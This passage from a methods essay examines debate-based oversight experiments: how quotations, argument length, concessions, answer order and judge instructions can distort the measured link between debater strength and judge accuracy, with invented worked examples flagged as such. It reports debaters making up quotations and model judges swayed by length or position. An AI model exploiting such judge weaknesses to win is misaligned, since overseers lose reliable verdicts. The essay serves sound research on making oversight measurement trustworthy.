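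This comparison concerns average accuracy, but the slope may also depend on quotations. In Khan's self-play debates, stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of them were genuine. Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement also increased the number of verified quotations within each base model. The trend might therefore mostly reflect how much of the story reaches the judge. If so, stronger debaters would still help a judge who cannot see the text, but not one who already has the whole problem.

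Running all 20 debaters in each of the three formats would test whether the trend depends on quotation. If the slope disappeared when debaters could argue but not quote, quotation would be the likely cause. Adjusting the original slope for the number of quotations takes less work, but the result is easy to misread. Stronger debaters help the judge partly by finding better quotations, so the original slope may reflect a real benefit even if it shrinks after the adjustment.

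Argument length affects measured debater strength. In a six-player tournament on 291 questions, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Elo rose with length. The team says that model judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are worse. Longer arguments therefore raise a debater's measured strength, and unless the extra words also help the judge find the truth, they bend the trend line downwards.

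The limit of 70 to 150 words in the main experiment reduces this problem but still lets one argument be twice as long as another. Since the selector was GPT-4-Turbo, which has the same bias, best-of-N may have picked candidates partly for their length. Critique-and-refinement also tended to produce longer arguments. Researchers could check whether the trend survives by cutting all arguments to the same length, then re-estimating the ratings and the slope.

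In Khan's tests with GPT-4-Turbo debaters and up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became much less accurate after the second round, while the GPT-4-Turbo judge held steady. The team still used three rounds, rather than the number that made debate look best, because debaters need a second round to criticise and a third to defend themselves.

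Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, or between debaters writing simultaneously and taking turns. They call the result on rounds a mildly negative sign, though they thought trained debaters might make better use of later rounds. The trained debaters at NYU did not make better use of them. All these comparisons are of average accuracy.

The number of rounds could still change the slope, because skill at rebuttal only helps in debates with several rounds. Kenton's Elo ratings came from opening arguments alone, so being good at answering an opponent would not have raised a debater's rating. A study that compares slopes at one round and three should estimate the ratings separately for each number of rounds.

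### Debaters that give up

If the wrong side concedes in a share c of debates, the judge always notices, and the right side never concedes, then

judge accuracy = c + (1 − c) × accuracy in the other debates

Suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates without a concession, whichever debater is arguing. If a weak debater concedes on 2% of questions and a strong one on 15%, measured accuracy rises from 70.6% with the weak debater to 74.5% with the strong one. This increase is as large as the gain at NYU, even though the judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood.

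Concessions can also hide a real trend. If the weak debater concedes on 15% of questions and the strong one on 2%, and judge accuracy in the other debates rises from 70% to 74%, overall accuracy is 74.5% with both debaters when concessions count as correct.

Conceding lowers a debater's Elo rating only slightly. Suppose a debater beats an equal opponent 70% of the time when arguing the right side and 30% when arguing the wrong side. If it starts conceding in 15% of its wrong-side debates, it wins only 25.5% of them, and its overall win rate falls from 50% to just under 48%. This lowers its rating by about 16 points. The ratings of Khan's debaters spanned roughly 400 points, so a more capable model could concede much more often than a weak one and still be rated far above it.

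Small changes in the instructions affect some models more than others. Khan and colleagues added a message in which the debater repeated its assigned answer before starting. This reduced concessions by Claude 2.1 and clearly raised its Elo, but had little effect on GPT-4-Turbo. Such a change moves only some of the points on the plot, so it can unintentionally alter the slope.

How often models conceded also depended on the type of question. They rarely conceded on QuALITY, where a long story usually contains something to quote for either answer. They conceded more on exam questions such as those in MMLU, where a convincing case for the wrong answer is hard to write, and better instructions did not prevent these concessions. This may partly explain why Kenton and colleagues found a larger correct-side advantage on closed tasks. They suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be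 helpful.

To check for this effect, researchers could have another model mark every concession without seeing the answer key, then report each debater's concession rate. They could also estimate the slope without concessions. Debaters probably concede most on easy questions, so deleting only the conceded debates would leave frequent conceders with a harder set. It is fairer to drop a question for every debater if any of them concedes on it, but this can remove many questions. If each of 20 debaters conceded on a different 2% of questions, 40% of the questions would be dropped.

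### Changes to the judge

With Khan's early instructions, the judge gave as much weight to made-up quotations as to genuine ones. The team tested this on 150 questions by relabelling verified quotations as unverified or removing the labels. Accuracy barely changed, whichever debater lost the verified labels. With stricter instructions, accuracy rose when the debater arguing for the wrong answer lost them and fell when the debater arguing for the right answer did.

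That test concerns average accuracy with altered transcripts. The instructions could easily also affect the slope, because weaker debaters used more fake quotations and a judge that ignored those quotations would affect them most. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a change in wording halved the gain from debate for one pair of models, though that result also concerns average accuracy.

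The two 2024 studies tested several of the same changes to the judge, and their results did not always agree. All the results in the table are for average accuracy.

| Change | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adding solved examples to the instructions | Helped GPT-4-Turbo, hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo | No significant gain from six examples |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Used in the best majority-vote setup, but training GPT-3.5-Turbo to copy human reasoning hurt | Hurt or made no significant difference |
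| Judging both answer orders | Recommended, because judges favour certain positions | No significant change in average accuracy |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, having the judge reason before its verdict should flatten the trend as well as lower accuracy, because a judge that ignores the debaters gains little when they improve. Testing this would require debaters of varying strength, each judged with and without the extra reasoning.

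Answer order can reverse a trend. Suppose the judge picks the first answer whenever the debate leaves it undecided, which happens in 40% of debates between weak debaters and 20% between strong ones. The judge is right in 80% of the other debates. If the correct answer comes first in half the debates, accuracy rises from 68% with weak debaters to 74% with strong ones. If the correct answer always comes first, the judge is right whenever it is undecided, and accuracy falls from 88% to 84%.

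These numbers are invented, but the risk exists in practice. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team always put the correct answer first when they judged debates in a single order. Khan's main results avoid the problem by averaging both orders. Kenton's team concludes that randomising the order is enough and takes half as much computation.

Capability is the only feature of the judge for which there is direct evidence about the slope. Khan used three judges and Kenton used two, and the slope held up in both studies. However, none of these judges was much stronger than the other models in its study.

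In the July 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, which protocol led to more accurate judgments depended on the judge. The debaters were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the judges were GPT-4 and two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers ranked the judges on each of three benchmarks by how well they did without help. The weakest judge was on average 6.3 points more accurate after disagreement resolution than after debate, while the two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate.

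The paper suggests that stronger judges can follow a complex debate and learn from the disagreement, while weaker judges find it easier to check an agreed answer. If this is right, researchers who test only a weak judge could wrongly conclude that debate is the worse protocol in general.

The evidence for a reversal is limited, however, because it comes from one pair of debaters and 367 questions. If the two protocols led to different verdicts on 40% of questions, an invented but plausible figure, each difference in accuracy between them would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The reversal may also come mostly from one judge, GPT-4. If the averages weight the three benchmarks equally, the separate results for the two small judges imply that GPT-4 was about 9 points more accurate after debate. The two small judges together were 4.3 points more accurate after disagreement resolution.

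The choice of questions also changed the result. With GPT-4o mini judging questions from SuperGPQA, a broad graduate-level benchmark, debate led by 3.6 points. Claude was right on 69% of those questions, so a judge could score well just by siding with Claude. When the researchers discarded questions at random until each debater was right about half the time, debate trailed by 9 points. Measuring accuracy in self-play avoids this problem because the same model argues both sides.

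All these results concern average accuracy, but they are still a good reason to estimate the strength trend with several judges before drawing conclusions about debate in general.

### How many choices create chance trends

Each choice described so far has more than one reasonable answer. Two selectors, three formats, two numbers of rounds, three judges and two ways of handling concessions give 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions of the experiment. At the usual 5% threshold, a single version has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant positive trend when there is none (and the same chance of showing a negative one). For k independent versions,

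chance of at least one false positive trend = 1 − 0.975^k

With 72 independent versions, the chance would be 84%. Real versions share debaters and questions, so they are far from independent. But even if the 72 were equivalent to only eight independent ones, the chance would be 18%, about seven times the chance for a single version.

This can happen even if researchers don't run all 72. They only need to make a few choices after seeing how those choices affect the result. A team might change the judge's instructions because the first plot looked noisy, and each such decision could be sensible on its own.

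The choice of outcome measure can also affect whether a result is significant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded people more than one that had been right half the time. The difference was significant when measured by the change in people's confidence (p = 0.026), but not when measured by whether the adviser won people over to its answer (p = 0.086). A team that chose its measure after seeing the data could have reported either result.

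The main results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* survive the Holm correction within each group of tests that the paper lists. But no correction for multiple tests can account for versions of the protocol that a team tried during development and left out of the count.

Khan and colleagues made many such choices, including temperatures, word limits and instructions for both debaters and judges. They tuned the debaters' instructions for Elo, which doesn't directly favour a steep slope. They also write that they matched the selector to the judge to maximise accuracy, and the matched version shows the clearer trend. The dates suggest they did not pick the better of two finished plots, since the main runs ended on 29 December 2023 and the appendix runs began on 3 January 2024. Earlier trials could still have influenced the choice.

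### Reporting every version

The best protection is to fix the analysis before collecting the data. For a strength trend, the plan should specify the debaters, judges, questions and protocol, as well as how to calculate the slope and handle concessions. It should also identify one main version and list the changes to test. Jones and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and designs, including both outcome measures, and their results table includes the predictions that failed.

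Researchers can then estimate the slope under every listed version and plot all the slopes with their confidence intervals, an approach known as multiverse analysis. Changing one feature at a time costs less than testing every combination, but it can miss interactions, such as a format that matters only with a weak judge. A team with more money could add a random sample of the other combinations.

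Researchers should also hold out one judge and one task, using neither while they adjust the protocol and running them once at the end. Khan's two other judges came close to this, but they read the same debates as the main judge. The held-out judge should preferably come from a company with no models in the study, which also reduces self-preference. For a QuALITY study, a task with no hidden text would be useful to hold out.

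The slopes in the next table are invented. They are in percentage points of judge accuracy per 100 Elo points, and each has a 95% margin of error of 1.4. Twenty debaters would give roughly that margin if they spanned 400 Elo points and were as closely related as Khan's debaters might be.

| Version (invented results) | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Different model as selector | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.6 |
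| One round instead of three | 1.9 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| Quotations only | 0.6 | −0.8 to 2.0 |
| Arguments only | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| Questions with concessions dropped | 1.3 | −0.1 to 2.7 |
| Held-out judge | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| Held-out task | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 |

Across the eight versions in the table, the median slope is 1.25, or 5 points of accuracy between the weakest and strongest debaters, and only three of the eight intervals exclude zero. A paper that reported only the main version would describe a larger, significant trend of 8 points over the same range.

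If there were no trend and the eight versions of the protocol had independent errors, the largest slope among them would average about 1.0. A team that always reported its best version would therefore typically find a gain of 4 points when there was none.

All eight slopes are positive, but because the versions share debaters, this is weaker evidence than eight independent positive slopes would be. A permutation test can account for the shared debaters. Researchers shuffle the accuracies among the debaters, using the same shuffle in every version, then recalculate the eight slopes and their median. If only 200 of 10,000 shuffles produce a median of at least 1.25, p is 0.02. Shuffling only among debaters built on the same base model would test whether accuracy rises with strength within a model.

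This table does not show that the trend needs both quotations and arguments. The slope's interval excludes zero in the main version and includes it in the quotations-only version, but the two slopes differ by 1.5, with a margin of error of about 2 if their errors are independent. Some of the error probably cancels out when one slope is subtracted from the other, because both versions use the same questions and debaters. Researchers should resample questions and debaters for both versions together and calculate an interval for the difference itself.

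The held-out results would support a trend with a new judge on the original kind of question. On the new task, the interval includes both no trend and a slope almost as steep as the main one, so the team would need to test more questions or more debaters on that task before claiming that the trend does or doesn't generalise.
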